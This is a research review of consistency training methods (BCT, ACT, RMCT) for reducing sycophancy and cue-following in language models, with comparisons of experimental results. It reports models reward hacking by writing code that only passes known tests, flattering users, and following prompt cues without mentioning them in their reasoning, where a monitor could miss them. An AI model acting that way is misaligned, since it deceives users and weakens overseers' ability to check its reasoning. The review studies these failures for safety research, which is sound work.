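Imran and colleagues left out the anchor. They picked the cued option at random from the wrong answers, so they expected the clean rate to change only if the model's answers changed overall. In their experiment, accuracy on clean prompts stayed within the margin of error.

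### Following and mentioning on two newer models

Imran and colleagues compared RMCT with BCT on Llama 3.1 8B, which they told to reason step by step, and GPT-OSS 20B, which does so by default. The training questions came from LogiQA, a set of logic problems, and HellaSwag, which tests common sense. Each wrapped prompt contained an argument that another model had written for a wrong option. The prompt presented it as someone else's and included a request not to let it bias the answer.

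The test used multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, with the trained cue and five others: suggested answers, planted answers, distractor facts, misleading worked examples and black squares. The researchers sampled one response to each clean prompt and each wrapped prompt. They counted how often the answer switched to the cued option, and how often the reasoning mentioned the cue in those cases. They trained each model at three learning rates and pooled the results to avoid picking a flattering setting. The table shows the changes from the original models.

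| Measure | Llama, BCT | Llama, RMCT | GPT-OSS, BCT | GPT-OSS, RMCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switches to the cued answer, trained cue | Large fall | Smaller fall | Large fall | Smaller fall |
| Switches to the cued answer, average of untrained cues | Fall | Similar fall | No significant change | Fall |
| Mentions after a switch, trained cue | Fall | No significant fall | Fall | Fall |
| Mentions after a switch, average of untrained cues | Fall | No significant fall | Fall | Rise |

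After BCT, both models mentioned the trained cue less often when they followed it. The untrained cues are more worrying because they changed GPT-OSS's answers about as often as before BCT, but the model mentioned them less in its reasoning. Cases where it followed a cue without mentioning it therefore almost certainly became more common.

The BCT control kept mentioning cues at close to the original rate, so fine-tuning on the model's own answers does not by itself cause the loss of cue mentions. The loss must come from pairing those answers with wrapped prompts.

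RMCT mostly avoided the drop in mentions, with two exceptions. GPT-OSS mentioned the trained cue significantly less often after RMCT. In a second experiment, which trained on misleading worked examples as well as wrong arguments, RMCT again reduced mentions, though much less than BCT did. Imran and colleagues' conclusion that RMCT keeps mentions close to the original rate is therefore too strong for the cues used in training. If models that discuss an argument are also more likely to accept it, RMCT would discourage both, which could explain the exceptions.

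### Could chance explain the missing mentions?

A switch between one response without the cue and one with it does not prove that the cue had any influence. A model that picks a particular wrong option 20% of the time, with or without a cue, will appear to switch to it on 0.2 × 0.8 = 16% of questions. Such switches are a concern here because average accuracy on clean prompts was below 20% for every model, so many answers were probably close to guesses.

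When a switch happens by chance, there is no influence from the cue for the model to mention. As training weakens a cue's effect, chance accounts for a larger share of the remaining switches, so the mention rate can fall even if the model conceals nothing. This may explain part of BCT's effect on the trained cue, where switches fell most.

Chance switches can't explain the results on untrained cues nearly as well. On GPT-OSS, BCT left the number of switches about the same, so the share due to chance should not have grown much. On Llama, BCT and RMCT reduced switches by similar amounts, but only BCT significantly reduced mentions. Both comparisons suggest that BCT taught the models not to mention the cues they followed.

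The definition of a mention is also broad. It covers any text that would make no sense without the cue, including indirect references that a monitor unaware of the cue might miss. The measured fall in mentions may therefore overstate how many useful warnings BCT removed.

### Cost and replication

RMCT needs fewer questions than BCT but more computation. Imran and colleagues used 64 questions for RMCT, with two prompts per question and 128 responses to each prompt, or 16,384 responses in total. For BCT they used 2,048 consistency examples and 2,048 general instruction examples, or 4,096 responses. Using fewer questions helps little when a program can add cues to thousands of existing ones, but it could matter more for failures where each training prompt takes effort to write.

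A comparison by Gupta and colleagues gives further evidence that RMCT reduces cue-following. They tested it against the standard versions of BCT, ACT and attention matching (AttCT) on the same data, and it did best on Llama by a wide margin. RMCT cut the share of correct answers that a suggested answer could overturn from 56% to 4%. It cut the average for five untrained cues from 42% to 19%, while no other method got that average below 32%. RMCT also had the lowest rates on Gemma, but the model's preference for D accounts for much of RMCT's lead on untrained cues.

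Those models answered without reasoning, so Gupta and colleagues also repeated RMCT with its original training program, prompts and step-by-step answers. The replication is not fully independent, because Prakhar Gupta co-wrote both papers. The table shows how often answers switched to the cued option at the middle of the three original learning rates. The model is presumably Llama, the only one the two papers share. The last column comes from logs released by Imran and colleagues.

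| Cue | Before training | Replication, first run | Replication, second run | Original run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong argument (trained) | 65% | 36% | 35% | 13–14% |
| Average of untrained cues | 42% | 38% | 31% | 32% |

RMCT reduced switches again, but on the trained cue the reduction was little more than half as large as in the original run. On untrained cues, the first rerun reduced switches much less than the original run did, while the second matched it. Each evaluation used only 100 questions per cue, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

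Gupta and colleagues suggest three possible causes for the gap: chance variation in a training run of only 16 updates, rounding when they merged the trained changes into the model's weights, and a difference in the size of the updates. Chance variation looks less likely for the trained cue, since the two replication runs agree closely. Rounding probably isn't enough to explain the gap either, because in their own experiments on Llama, merging the weights raised cue-following after RMCT by only one to three points. The size of the updates is therefore a plausible cause, but they could not inspect the settings of the commercial training service that Imran and colleagues had used.

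The replication measured the models' answers but not whether their reasoning mentioned the cue. The evidence that RMCT is better at keeping cues visible in the reasoning therefore still comes from Imran and colleagues' original runs with two small models.

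## Does the model also learn to ignore cues that are right?

Users are often right. A pharmacist who asks about a drug interaction and adds a guess may know more about it than the model, and a model that gives the guess some weight will sometimes correct its own mistake. Consistency training discourages this, because every loss described so far is lowest when the model ignores the cue, whether the cue is right or wrong.

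In Gupta and colleagues' training data, BCT's target contradicted 144 of the 239 correct cues for Gemma-2-2B and 114 for Llama-3.1-8B, because the models had got those questions wrong without a cue. Overall, the cues were right 20% of the time, no better than random guessing among four options, so the data gave the models no reason to follow them.

A fix is *selective* if the model resists wrong cues but still uses right ones. In October 2026, Gupta and colleagues tested whether BCT, ACT, attention matching (AttCT) and RMCT are selective by training both models on the same questions with each method. They wrote down their predictions before each experiment, and 14 of the 27 were correct. Several others missed by less than the margin of error, but the predictions that two changes to BCT would make it selective on Gemma clearly failed.

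### Right cues lose about as much influence as wrong ones

The researchers measured two rates:

harmful-cue following = share of questions answered correctly without a cue on which a wrong cue makes the model give the cued answer

helpful-cue following = share of questions answered wrongly without a cue on which a right cue makes the model answer correctly

They then divided the drop in how often the model followed helpful cues by the drop in how often it followed harmful ones. If training cut the rate for harmful cues from 50% to 20% and the rate for helpful cues from 80% to 70%, the ratio would be 10/30, or 0.33. They counted a fix as selective if the ratio was at most 0.5 and the rate for harmful cues fell by at least 5 percentage points.

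Across 400 questions, six wordings of the cue and four positions in the prompt, the ratio was between 1.10 and 1.36 for every method except BCT on Llama, where it was 3.55 because the rate of following wrong cues had fallen by only 4 points. Ratios above 1 make the loss look slightly worse than it is, because the original models followed right cues more often than wrong ones, so that rate had further to fall. When each drop is measured as a proportion of its starting rate, the ratios were 0.84 to 1.06, again except for BCT on Llama, which is still far from selective.

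The two rates are harder to compare because they come from different questions. A cue of either kind usually changes a model's wrong answers more easily than its correct ones. Gupta and colleagues therefore also gave right and wrong cues on the same questions, all of which the model answered wrongly without a cue. The table shows how often the model gave the cued answer when the cue came before the options.

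| Model and method | Right cue: before training | After | Wrong cue: before training | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, BCT | 62% | 6% | 57% | 5% |
| Gemma, ACT | 66% | 9% | 58% | 4% |
| Gemma, AttCT | 66% | 12% | 59% | 8% |
| Gemma, RMCT | 61% | 11% | 56% | 4% |
| Llama, BCT | 63% | 24% | 57% | 17% |
| Llama, ACT | 66% | 18% | 57% | 15% |
| Llama, AttCT | 66% | 21% | 56% | 17% |
| Llama, RMCT | 58% | 5% | 56% | 5% |

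Training reduces cue-following for both right and wrong cues, and the two reductions never differ by more than 7 points. RMCT on Gemma comes closest to being selective, because the model rarely follows cues after training but favours right ones more than it did before.

The original models were hardly selective either. They followed right cues only 2 to 10 points more often than wrong ones. This is unsurprising, because "I think the answer is B" doesn't help a model judge whether the user is right. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that a change of answer should be judged by the support available at the time, not by whether the new answer turns out to be correct. By that standard, a model that disregards a bare guess has made no mistake. The guess is still weak evidence if users tend to be right, so ignoring it can reduce accuracy. It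 would be much worse if the model also stopped responding to good arguments and reliable sources, which Gupta and colleagues did not test.

Their models were also small and answered with a single letter, so they could not work through the problem to check a suggestion. But reasoning may not prevent the loss. Gupta and colleagues cite a study by Tang and Khanna, who trained two 32-billion-parameter reasoning models toward a target equivalent to BCT's. Those models also became less likely to agree with a user who suggested the correct answer.

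### The fix fades when the cue comes late

All the training cues came before the question. The next table shows how much of the original model's tendency to follow wrong cues each method removed, both when the cue came before the question and when it appeared in each of three other places. A negative number means the trained model followed wrong cues more often than the original.

| Model and method | Before the question | Just before the options | Just after the options | End of the prompt |
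|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, BCT | 95% | 89% | 40% | 18% |
| Gemma, ACT | 92% | 79% | 13% | 9% |
| Gemma, AttCT | 91% | 78% | 6% | 3% |
| Gemma, RMCT | 92% | 92% | 54% | 38% |
| Llama, BCT | 72% | 46% | −15% | −21% |
| Llama, ACT | 93% | 70% | 10% | 7% |
| Llama, AttCT | 92% | 67% | 7% | 5% |
| Llama, RMCT | 97% | 92% | 75% | 62% |

A user may well paste in a question with its options and add a guess underneath, where most of these fixes would do little. Late cues also had a stronger effect on the original Gemma, which followed wrong cues on 49% of questions when they came first and on 88% when they came last.

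Gupta and colleagues also compared only those combinations of wording and position that the original model had followed at similar rates. ACT on Llama still removed 82% of harmful-cue following when the cue came before the options and 17% when it came after, so the cues' initial strength does not explain the pattern. Unfamiliar wording mattered much less than position. When the cue came before the options, most methods worked nearly as well on wordings unlike those in training as on familiar ones.

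On Llama, RMCT kept most of its effect in every position. Its loss function may not be the reason, because RMCT also trained more of the model's weights than the other methods did. On Gemma, RMCT's advantage comes mostly from the model's tendency to answer D. With a stricter count that corrects for this tendency, RMCT removed only 18% just after the options and 10% at the end, less than BCT.

Varying the position of the cues in BCT's training data made the model less likely to follow harmful cues, but also less likely to follow helpful ones. On Llama, this version reduced how often the model followed helpful cues by about 33 points and harmful cues by 23, compared with 15 and 4 for ordinary BCT.

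### The same attention heads still carry the cue

In earlier work, Gupta and colleagues identified a few attention heads through which a cue reaches the answer. *Reader* heads attend from the answer position to the suggested letter, and *writer* heads carry much of the cue's effect on the answer. If consistency training had stopped the model from using these heads, any remaining errors would have to come from some other mechanism.

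To check, the researchers took questions on which a trained model still switched from the correct answer to the wrong one suggested by the cue. They overwrote the activations of these heads (seven in Gemma, three in Llama) with the values from the clean prompt. This corrected 84–91% of the errors on Gemma and 60–81% on Llama, similar to the results in the original models (82% for Gemma and 65% for Llama). Overwriting random heads in the same layers corrected at most 12%.

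The test covers only cases where the training failed, most of which involve cues absent from the training data. It would be surprising if the heads had stopped carrying cues that the training hardly affected. On the trained cue alone, the correction rates were similar, at 72–97%, but the Llama rates are based on 5 to 34 errors per method.

In a second experiment, the researchers copied the trained model's attention weights into the original model, one block of layers at a time, to find which part of the model contains the fix. For ACT and AttCT, copying either of the two blocks before the reader and writer heads reproduced 49–73% of the fix, while copying the layers after the heads reproduced at most 8%. But for BCT on Llama, the later layers reproduced a quarter of the fix. The researchers could not test RMCT this way because it had also changed other weights.

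On questions that ACT and AttCT fixed, Gemma's reader heads attended about a fifth less to the trained cue. Where the cue still worked, their attention hardly changed. This correlation suggests, but doesn't prove, that the two methods partly weaken the cue's signal before it reaches the heads. That would also help explain why they reduce the influence of right cues as well as wrong ones, since both presumably affect the answer in the same way.

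### Does later fine-tuning undo the fix?

If the heads still work, further training might strengthen the signal again. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned every model on 2,000 harmless instruction examples and repeated the test. Harmful-cue following on the trained cue rose from 12% to 19% for the Gemma model trained with BCT, and from 4% to 19% for the Llama model trained with RMCT.

It also rose in the original models, which had no consistency training to undo, from 49% to 59% on Gemma and from 56% to 70% on Llama. Much of the relapse therefore seems to be a general effect of the fine-tuning. After subtracting the original model's rise, ACT on Llama had the largest loss, and even that loss was within the margin of error. The subtraction may understate the loss for RMCT on Llama, which started close to zero. In log-odds, a scale that gives more weight to changes near zero, RMCT's rise was almost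 three times the original model's.

Signs of relapse were clearer on cues that were not in the training data. On Gemma, ACT and AttCT lost roughly 40–50% of their modest improvement on these cues, beyond the general rise. A developer who fine-tunes a model after consistency training would need to rerun the cue tests.

### Can better targets make BCT selective?

Gupta and colleagues tried two kinds of training target that take account of whether the cue might be right. Bayes-BCT treats the user as a source with a fixed reliability r and samples its target answer from

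P(target = a) ∝ P₀(a | clean) × L(a)

P₀ is the original model's probability for answer a. L(a) is r for the suggested option and (1 − r)/(K − 1) for each of the others, where K is the number of options. Suppose r = 0.8 and there are four options, with the model giving C a probability of 70% and the others 10% each. If the user suggests B, the target is B 57% of the time. The cue has less effect when the model is more confident in its own answer, so if the model had started with 95% on C and 2% on B, the target would be B only about 20% of the time.

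The other variant, gold-gated BCT, uses the answer key. It keeps the model's clean answer as the target when that answer is correct. When the clean answer is wrong but the cue is right, it replaces the target with the correct answer. It drops questions where both are wrong.

Neither Bayes-BCT nor gold-gated BCT made the models selective about which cues to ignore. On Gemma, ordinary BCT lowered helpful-cue following by 38 points and harmful-cue following by 30. Bayes-BCT at r = 0.8 lowered them by 28 and 19 points, and gold-gated BCT by 24 and 23, so both variants mainly weakened the effect of the training. On Llama, neither clearly reduced harmful-cue following. Gold-gated BCT showed a hint of selectivity in the same-question test on Gemma, where the trained model followed right cues 21% of the time and wrong ones 11%.

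The training data may be part of the problem, since roughly two thirds of Gemma's training cues were wrong even after the filtering for gold-gated BCT. A model that answers with one letter also has little basis for judging a cue when it does not know the answer.

The self-training control shows that some of the loss is unrelated to cues. On Gemma, it lowered helpful-cue following by 17 points and harmful-cue following by 16, about half of BCT's effect on each. On Llama, the same control raised both.

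### What happens when the user has evidence?

A model has little reason to change its answer because of an unsupported guess, but more reason to change it because of a relevant document. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested the two cases separately on four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. If the model answered correctly, a simulated user suggested a wrong answer and asked whether the model was sure, and if it answered incorrectly, the user supplied a note that supported the correct answer.

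They then used DPO to train the models to keep correct answers under pressure. On a fact-checking dataset, Llama-3.1-8B gave in 33 points less often after training, but it also corrected itself 54 points less often when shown a reference note. Three of the four models gave in less often on all four datasets, but in nine of those twelve model-dataset pairs, at least one measure of correction got worse. Some of these losses were only a point or two, and on questions about obscure facts, Llama-3.1-8B gave in less and corrected itself more. The fourth model, Qwen3-8B, rarely gave in before training and did so more often afterward.

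Adding examples of justified corrections to the training data helped, but the two abilities still did not improve together in 7 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset. The notes always supported the correct answer, so a model could score well by accepting every note. The experiment therefore measures how readily a model accepts evidence, but doesn't test whether it can judge that evidence.

Shapira and colleagues found a similar link in frontier models. They inserted claims that contradicted the model's answer and attributed them either to the user or to a source described as reliable, such as a textbook. Half of the claims were correct. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's claim much less often than Claude Sonnet 5 (21% vs. 78%), but it also adopted the reliable source's claim much less often (27% vs. 98%). Opus may be less likely to change its answers in general, so they also compared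 each model with itself under different system prompts. Prompts that warned only against deferring to the user also made the models less responsive to reliable sources, and the two effects were closely correlated (0.87).

Models also seem to use some of the same weights for sycophantic answers and for accepting valid corrections. In two open models with billions of weights, Shapira and colleagues looked for those that supported sycophantic answers and set 1,000 of them to zero. This reduced sycophancy and left scores on general tests nearly unchanged, but the models also accepted fewer valid corrections from reliable sources. When the researchers repeated the search using only examples with reliable sources, about a third of the weights they found were the same as in the first search.

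These interventions make it plausible that training against unsupported cues could also weaken a model's response to supported ones, although none of them was consistency training. A test that uses only bare suggestions would not detect that effect.

### Rewarding the model for using right cues

Two other methods use correct answers, which consistency training does without, to teach the model when a change of answer is right.

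In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) had two small models discuss trivia questions and generated several alternative replies at each turn. They scored each reply by whether it was correct and how many correct answers it led to, and used DPO to train models to prefer the better reply. The better reply resisted a wrong answer in half of the training pairs and accepted a right one in the other half. The table compares this balanced training with training only on the examples of resistance.

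| Model and training | Keeps a right answer when challenged | Accepts a correction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, before training | 27% | 59% |
| Resistance only | 55% | 19% |
| Balanced | 62% | 60% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, before training | 55% | 62% |
| Resistance only | 51% | 14% |
| Balanced | 80% | 69% |

Training only for resistance made both models reject most corrections. With the balanced data, they kept right answers more often and accepted corrections at least as often as before. This is much better than anything Gupta and colleagues achieved by changing BCT's targets. Two differences are that the models here argued in full sentences and that DPO also trains a model away from the worse reply.

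Whether the balanced model switches to a proposed answer depends largely on its own knowledge. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues could predict with 96% accuracy whether the 8B model would switch, using only the probabilities it gave to its own answer and to the proposed one. It tended to switch when it gave the proposed answer a higher probability. This works when the model can recognise a right answer it failed to produce, but it would not help a model that is confidently wrong.

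Wang, Zhao and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model on two-option questions in *Making Bias Non-Predictive* (2026). Each prompt contained a remark such as "90% of people believe option X is better", which was right exactly half the time. They rewarded the model for every correct answer, whether or not it agreed with the remark.

On new subjects, Qwen3-4B's accuracy rose from 70.1% to 83.3% when the prompt included a wrong remark, and from 83.8% to 91.9% when it included a right one. Training on both kinds of remark was essential. When the researchers trained the model only on wrong remarks, it kept its clean-prompt answer on 71% of questions with a right remark, down from 90%, because it had learned to avoid the popular option.

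However, Wang and colleagues' stated goal is for the model to answer as if the remark were absent, not to use remarks that are right. With two options, a remark that is right half the time carries no information. Their reward even slightly favors opposing the remark. A correct answer earns 1 point, plus 0.5 if the remark is wrong. The model loses 0.5 for following a wrong remark and 0.3 for rejecting a right one. A model with no idea of the answer would average 0.25 by following the remark and 0.6 by opposing it.

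The trained model still seemed to benefit from correct remarks. They raised its accuracy 7.5 points above its accuracy on clean prompts, while wrong remarks lowered it by only 1.1 points. Before training, the gain and the loss were both about 7 points. Since the model reasons before it answers, it may have learned to check a remark against its own reasoning.

A separate test with only correct expert endorsements supports the same conclusion. Accuracy with the endorsement rose from 84.7% before training to 89.3% after. Judging by these percentages, the test appears to have had about 150 questions, so the difference would be seven answers.

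## What happens when the behaviour being copied is itself bad?

The main consistency methods all train the model to match its own behaviour on the clean prompt. BCT copies the model's words, ACT its activations and RMCT its answer rates, and none of them checks whether that behaviour is good. If a model flatters the user in 80% of its responses to clean prompts and 40% of its responses to wrapped ones, perfectly successful training would raise the rate on wrapped prompts to 80%.

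Wrong exam answers are fairly harmless targets. The danger is a clean response that already contains the fault the developer wants to remove.

### Consistency training on deliberately faulty models

David Africa and Arathi Mani of the UK AI Security Institute tested this directly in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*. They fine-tuned open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters to have one of four faults, which gave them 108 faulty models:

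- Reward hacking means exploiting the way a task is graded instead of doing the task, for example by writing code that only passes the known tests.
- Emergent misalignment is harmful behaviour on many subjects that appears after fine-tuning on one narrow kind of bad data, here risky financial advice.
- Spurious correlation means relying on an accidental pattern. These models learned to rate restaurant reviews as positive if they mentioned the ambiance.
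- For sycophancy, the training data had about 20 examples in which a user correctly worked out a greatest common divisor and the model confirmed it. The models then confirmed wrong answers too.

The researchers then trained the faulty models with BCT, ACT or one of five other methods. These five turn a model's own answers into training labels without pairing clean and wrapped prompts. The first keeps whichever of three answers the model gives the highest probability. The second generates answers in three different ways and uses a separate ranking model to choose one. The third keeps an answer only if it agrees with the model's answer in another format. In the fourth, the model revises a draft. In the fifth, it grades its own answer and trains on the answer with the grade attached.

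The table shows the average change in each fault, in percentage points, for models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. The last column shows a control in which the model trained on its most likely answer to each prompt, with no selection or revision.

| Fault | Rate before | BCT | ACT | Average of the other five | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 76% | −48.5 | −55.2 | −9.1 | −7.1 |
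| Emergent misalignment | 18% | −17.5 | −17.2 | −1.8 | −0.8 |
| Spurious correlation | 40% | −13.2 | +9.5 | −0.3 | +1.2 |
| Sycophancy | 78% | +10.0 | +18.8 | +4.2 | −0.7 |

Reward hacking and emergent misalignment usually fell, while sycophancy usually rose. BCT and ACT had much larger effects than the other five methods. The average effect of those five on reward hacking depends heavily on one of them, the method with the ranking model (−27.7 points). ACT lowered sycophancy in only 2 of 20 runs. BCT lowered it in 7 of 20, which is compatible with chance.

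The large reductions from BCT and ACT are less impressive because training left these models barely able to answer questions. They averaged 26% and 28% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, while models trained with the other five methods averaged 52–53%. A badly damaged model may stop hacking tests because it can no longer work out how. Damage could also distort the sycophancy results, since the AI judge had to label even responses that made little sense as either agreeing with the user or correcting them.

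As a side effect, training also increased compliance with harmful requests. On the StrongREJECT test, which gives higher scores to more harmful answers, the average score rose from 0.003 to 0.113, and scores rose in 489 of 494 runs. One passage in the paper's appendix mistakenly treats this as an improvement in safety.

### Does choosing the best answer make the fault worse?

Several of the five methods generate k answers and train on the one with the highest score. Africa and Mani prove that the effect depends on how the score relates to the fault:

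η(s) = P(answer has the fault | its score is s)

If η rises with the score, choosing the highest-scoring of k independent answers makes the fault more common, and a larger k increases the effect. Selection makes the fault less common if η falls with the score, and doesn't change how common it is if η is flat.

Suppose half of a model's answers get a high score and half a low one, and that 70% of the high-scoring answers are sycophantic but only 30% of the low-scoring ones. A random answer is sycophantic 50% of the time. If we instead sample three answers and keep the one with the highest score, that answer has an 87.5% chance of being a high-scoring one, so it is sycophantic with probability 0.875 × 0.7 + 0.125 × 0.3 = 65%. With eight answers, the probability rises to almost 70%. If the two rates were swapped, choosing from three answers would lower sycophancy to 35%.

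In the experiments, the fault rate η usually differed by less than 10 points between the highest- and lowest-scoring answers, so selection could explain only small changes.

Africa and Mani also varied k while training one model, Llama-3.1-8B, against reward hacking. Selecting from 16 answers reduced hacking less than training on one answer with no selection. This evidence is weak because the difference appears to be only a few responses. The reported percentages appear to correspond to 41 cases of hacking in 180 responses before training, with 6 to 9 fewer cases after training with one answer and 3 or 4 fewer with 16.

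The control, which trained on the model's most likely answers, gives better evidence. It reduced reward hacking by 7.1 points, most of the 9.1-point average for the five methods. Africa and Mani conclude that the main cause is a shift in the kind of text the model trains on, not the choice among answers. This fits the small changes, but it doesn't explain why BCT and the method with the ranking model both reduced reward hacking significantly more than the control did. For BCT, the damage to the models may be part of the reason.

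Africa and Mani suggest that one fault fades while another grows because consistency training weakens behaviour that varies and strengthens behaviour that is already stable. Sycophantic answers followed a rigid template of praise and agreement, while reward hacking took many forms and so should have weakened. But reward hacking rose in all ten runs on models with 70 billion parameters, by an average of 23 points. They suggest that larger models hack more coherently, which would fit the explanation, but they had only one run for each combination of model and method.

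### Why sycophancy rose here but fell in other experiments

Irpan and colleagues reduced sycophancy with the same two methods, BCT and ACT. Africa and Mani attribute the difference to the starting models. Ordinary models rarely flatter on a clean prompt, so their clean responses are good targets. The deliberately faulty models were already sycophantic, so their own responses often contained the fault.

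This removes the contradiction in principle, but it doesn't fully explain the results for BCT and ACT. In the paper's example, the clean prompt asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21, with no suggested answer for the model to agree with, so a clean response should be an ordinary calculation. The damage to the models is another possible cause.

For the other five methods, nearly all of the 4.2-point average rise in sycophancy came from one base model, Llama-3.1-8B. Sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in that model and fell by 0.2 in its instruction-tuned version. Each of the five models contributed about the same number of runs, so Llama-3.1-8B accounts for about 4.0 points of the average. The experiments therefore show that consistency training can strengthen sycophancy, but not that it usually does so in the instruction-tuned models people use.

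### When training against one fault changes another

A clean response can also be a good training target for one problem but a bad one for another. Gautam and colleagues tested this on Gemma-3-27B by training it against one problem and measuring others. Lower is better in every column of the table. Frustration is the average score, from 0 to 10, that an AI judge gives the model's replies while a simulated user keeps rejecting its answers to maths puzzles.

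| Training | Sycophancy (BRR ratio) | Jailbreak success | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 49% | 4.50 |
| Against sycophancy, with MLPCT | 0.04 | 47% | 5.91 |
| Against jailbreaks, with BCT | 0.42 | 51% | 0.81 |
| For calm under rejection, with BCT | 0.94 | 87% | 0.54 |

Gautam and colleagues argue that training on one problem transfers to another when both call for the same response. Jailbreaks and wrong suggestions both push the model to follow a misleading instruction, and it should resist both. Calm training instead teaches the model to keep helping, which is the wrong response to a jailbreak.

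The explanation is sensible, but both main results have problems. The jailbreak training didn't reduce jailbreaks, so it is hard to see how resistance to them could have carried over to sycophancy. The 0.42 may be a BRR mislabelled as a ratio. The table gives 0.04 for the model trained against sycophancy, which matches its remaining BRR in the detailed results rather than its ratio of about 0.15. If 0.42 is also a BRR, it is higher than the untrained model's 0.27.

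The rise in jailbreak success from 49% to 87% is just as uncertain. An appendix gives the same two numbers for the same training and jailbreak collection, but as the share of harmful requests that the model *refused*, which would mean that calm training made the model much safer. The paper does not resolve this contradiction.

Other results support the idea that the calm-trained model became too accommodating. Its BRR for wrong arguments rose by 14.4 points. Another test's prompt listed biographical facts about figures such as Hitler or Genghis Khan, which can lead a model to adopt their persona. When the facts came after the question, the model's average score for agreement with human values fell from 77.8 to 48.0 out of 100. When they came first, the score rose from 52.6 to 62.5, so even this side effect depended on the order of the prompt.

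### Checking the clean responses first

A faulty model can still improve if it behaves well in some setting and training can copy that behaviour. Gautam and colleagues found such a case in *inoculation prompting*, a technique for fine-tuning on data that contains a harmful trait. During training, a system prompt describes the trait, so the model learns to show it mainly when that prompt is present, but anyone who restores the prompt can bring the trait back.

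Three models fine-tuned this way on data about extreme sports gave almost no misaligned answers without the system prompt, but 29–40% of their answers were misaligned when it was restored. The researchers then used BCT to train the models to answer with the prompt as they had without it. This removed 96–100% of the misalignment, whereas the same amount of ordinary instruction training removed only part of it. BCT also worked on most paraphrases of the prompt, though some openly malicious instructions still produced bad answers.

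As a safeguard, they also tried discarding clean responses that an AI judge scored below 50 out of 100 for alignment or coherence. This left about 126 of 200 training pairs and worked about as well as using them all, which is unsurprising because the clean responses were rarely misaligned to begin with. The experiment shows that filtering does little harm, but not how much it would help a model whose clean responses are often bad.

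Irpan and colleagues' jailbreak filter, which kept only requests that the model refused when they were asked plainly, serves the same purpose. A judge can easily recognise refusals, but a filter for factual errors would need the right answers, and not needing them is one of consistency training's main advantages. Filtering also cannot create good behaviour. If 78% of a model's clean responses were faulty, a perfect filter would leave 22 usable examples out of every 100, and if all of them were faulty, it would leave none.

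Africa and Mani therefore recommend reducing stable faults such as sycophancy before consistency training, for example with supervised training or human feedback. They also recommend repeating safety tests afterwards, on a model of the size the developer plans to release.

### When neither prompt is clean

Sometimes a model responds inconsistently to two similar prompts and neither response is the obvious standard for the other, as when it writes a harsh critique of Christianity but refuses to write one of Islam. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied such pairs of prompts, including pairs on socialism and capitalism, and on gun control and gun rights.

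They measured *sentiment consistency*, which is high when a model treats both sides with the same tone, framing and scepticism. They also measured *helpfulness consistency*, which, despite its name, scores each response separately for how directly and fully it does what the user asked. A model that refuses or hedges on everything scores well on sentiment consistency and badly on helpfulness consistency, while one that enthusiastically argues whatever the user wants can do the reverse.

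Phan and colleagues report that rewarding symmetry alone pushes a model toward hedging and refusal, while rewarding helpfulness alone leads it to adopt the user's slant uncritically. They therefore used both rewards in one reinforcement learning run. For prompts that train symmetry, the reward is

reward = balance × helpfulness

The balance term is highest when a judge places the response midway between a left-leaning and a right-leaning example. The reward multiplies balance by helpfulness, so balance cannot make up for an unhelpful answer. An evasive response that scored 1.0 for balance and 0.1 for helpfulness would get a reward of 0.1, while a fully helpful response with a balance score of 0.6 would get 0.6. On a separate set of prompts, the reward depends on helpfulness alone.

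With about 500 prompts of each kind, Qwen3-14B's sentiment consistency rose from 20.9% to 61.5% and its helpfulness consistency from 51.6% to 95.1%. Different AI models judged the training and the test, so Qwen3-14B did not simply learn one judge's preferences. Its score on an existing test of whether models treat opposing political requests alike rose from 82% to 98%.

The main results compare the original model only with the one trained on both rewards, so they don't show how badly either reward works alone. A prompting experiment does support the concern. When the researchers gave Claude models a system prompt that Anthropic wrote to make them even-handed, sentiment consistency rose, but helpfulness consistency fell by about as much.

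The second reward prevents evasion but does not guarantee that the midpoint is fair. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the left- and right-leaning examples. If its right-leaning examples were more extreme than its left-leaning ones, the midpoint would sit too far to the right, and training would teach the model to treat that slant as balanced. Phan and colleagues checked the examples for this skew before training but did not compare them with examples written by people.

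## Did general capability stay flat?

Scores on general tests moved by at most 2.5 points in the main sycophancy experiments with BCT and ACT. In another experiment, BCT left a small reasoning model unable to solve most mathematics problems. Much of the difference comes from who wrote the target responses, how strongly the researchers trained the models and what other data they added.

The table gives the main scores, in percent except for MT-Bench, with 95% intervals in brackets where published. GPQA-Diamond is a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science. IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions, such as a word limit. MT-Bench grades a model's replies in short conversations on a scale of 1 to 10. The "three tests" are GSM-8K (school mathematics), HellaSwag (common sense) and TruthfulQA (popular misconceptions).

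| Model | Test | Before | After BCT | After the other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Chua and colleagues, sycophancy (other method: self-training control)** | | | | |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Four question sets | 62.9 | 61.5 (59.2–63.8) | 61.1 (58.8–63.4) |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | MT-Bench | 8.35 | 8.41 | – |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Repeating a user's mistakes | 52.4 | 45.0 (43.5–46.5) | 49.5 (47.9–51.1) |
| **Irpan and colleagues, sycophancy (other method: ACT)** | | | | |
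| Gemma 2 2B | MMLU | 61.0 | 61.6 (60.5–62.7) | 58.6 (57.5–59.7) |
| Gemma 2 27B | MMLU | 76.9 | 78.7 (77.8–79.6) | 77.7 (76.7–78.6) |
| Gemma 3 4B | MMLU | 65.9 | 66.0 (64.9–67.0) | 66.5 (65.5–67.5) |
| Gemma 3 27B | MMLU | 81.4 | 82.3 (81.5–83.2) | 83.3 (82.5–84.1) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | MMLU | 90.3 | 89.1 (88.4–89.8) | 87.8 (87.1–88.5) |
| **Irpan and colleagues, jailbreaks (other method: stale data)** | | | | |
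| Gemma 3 4B | MMLU | not given | 65.9 (64.8–66.9) | 64.3 (63.3–65.4) |
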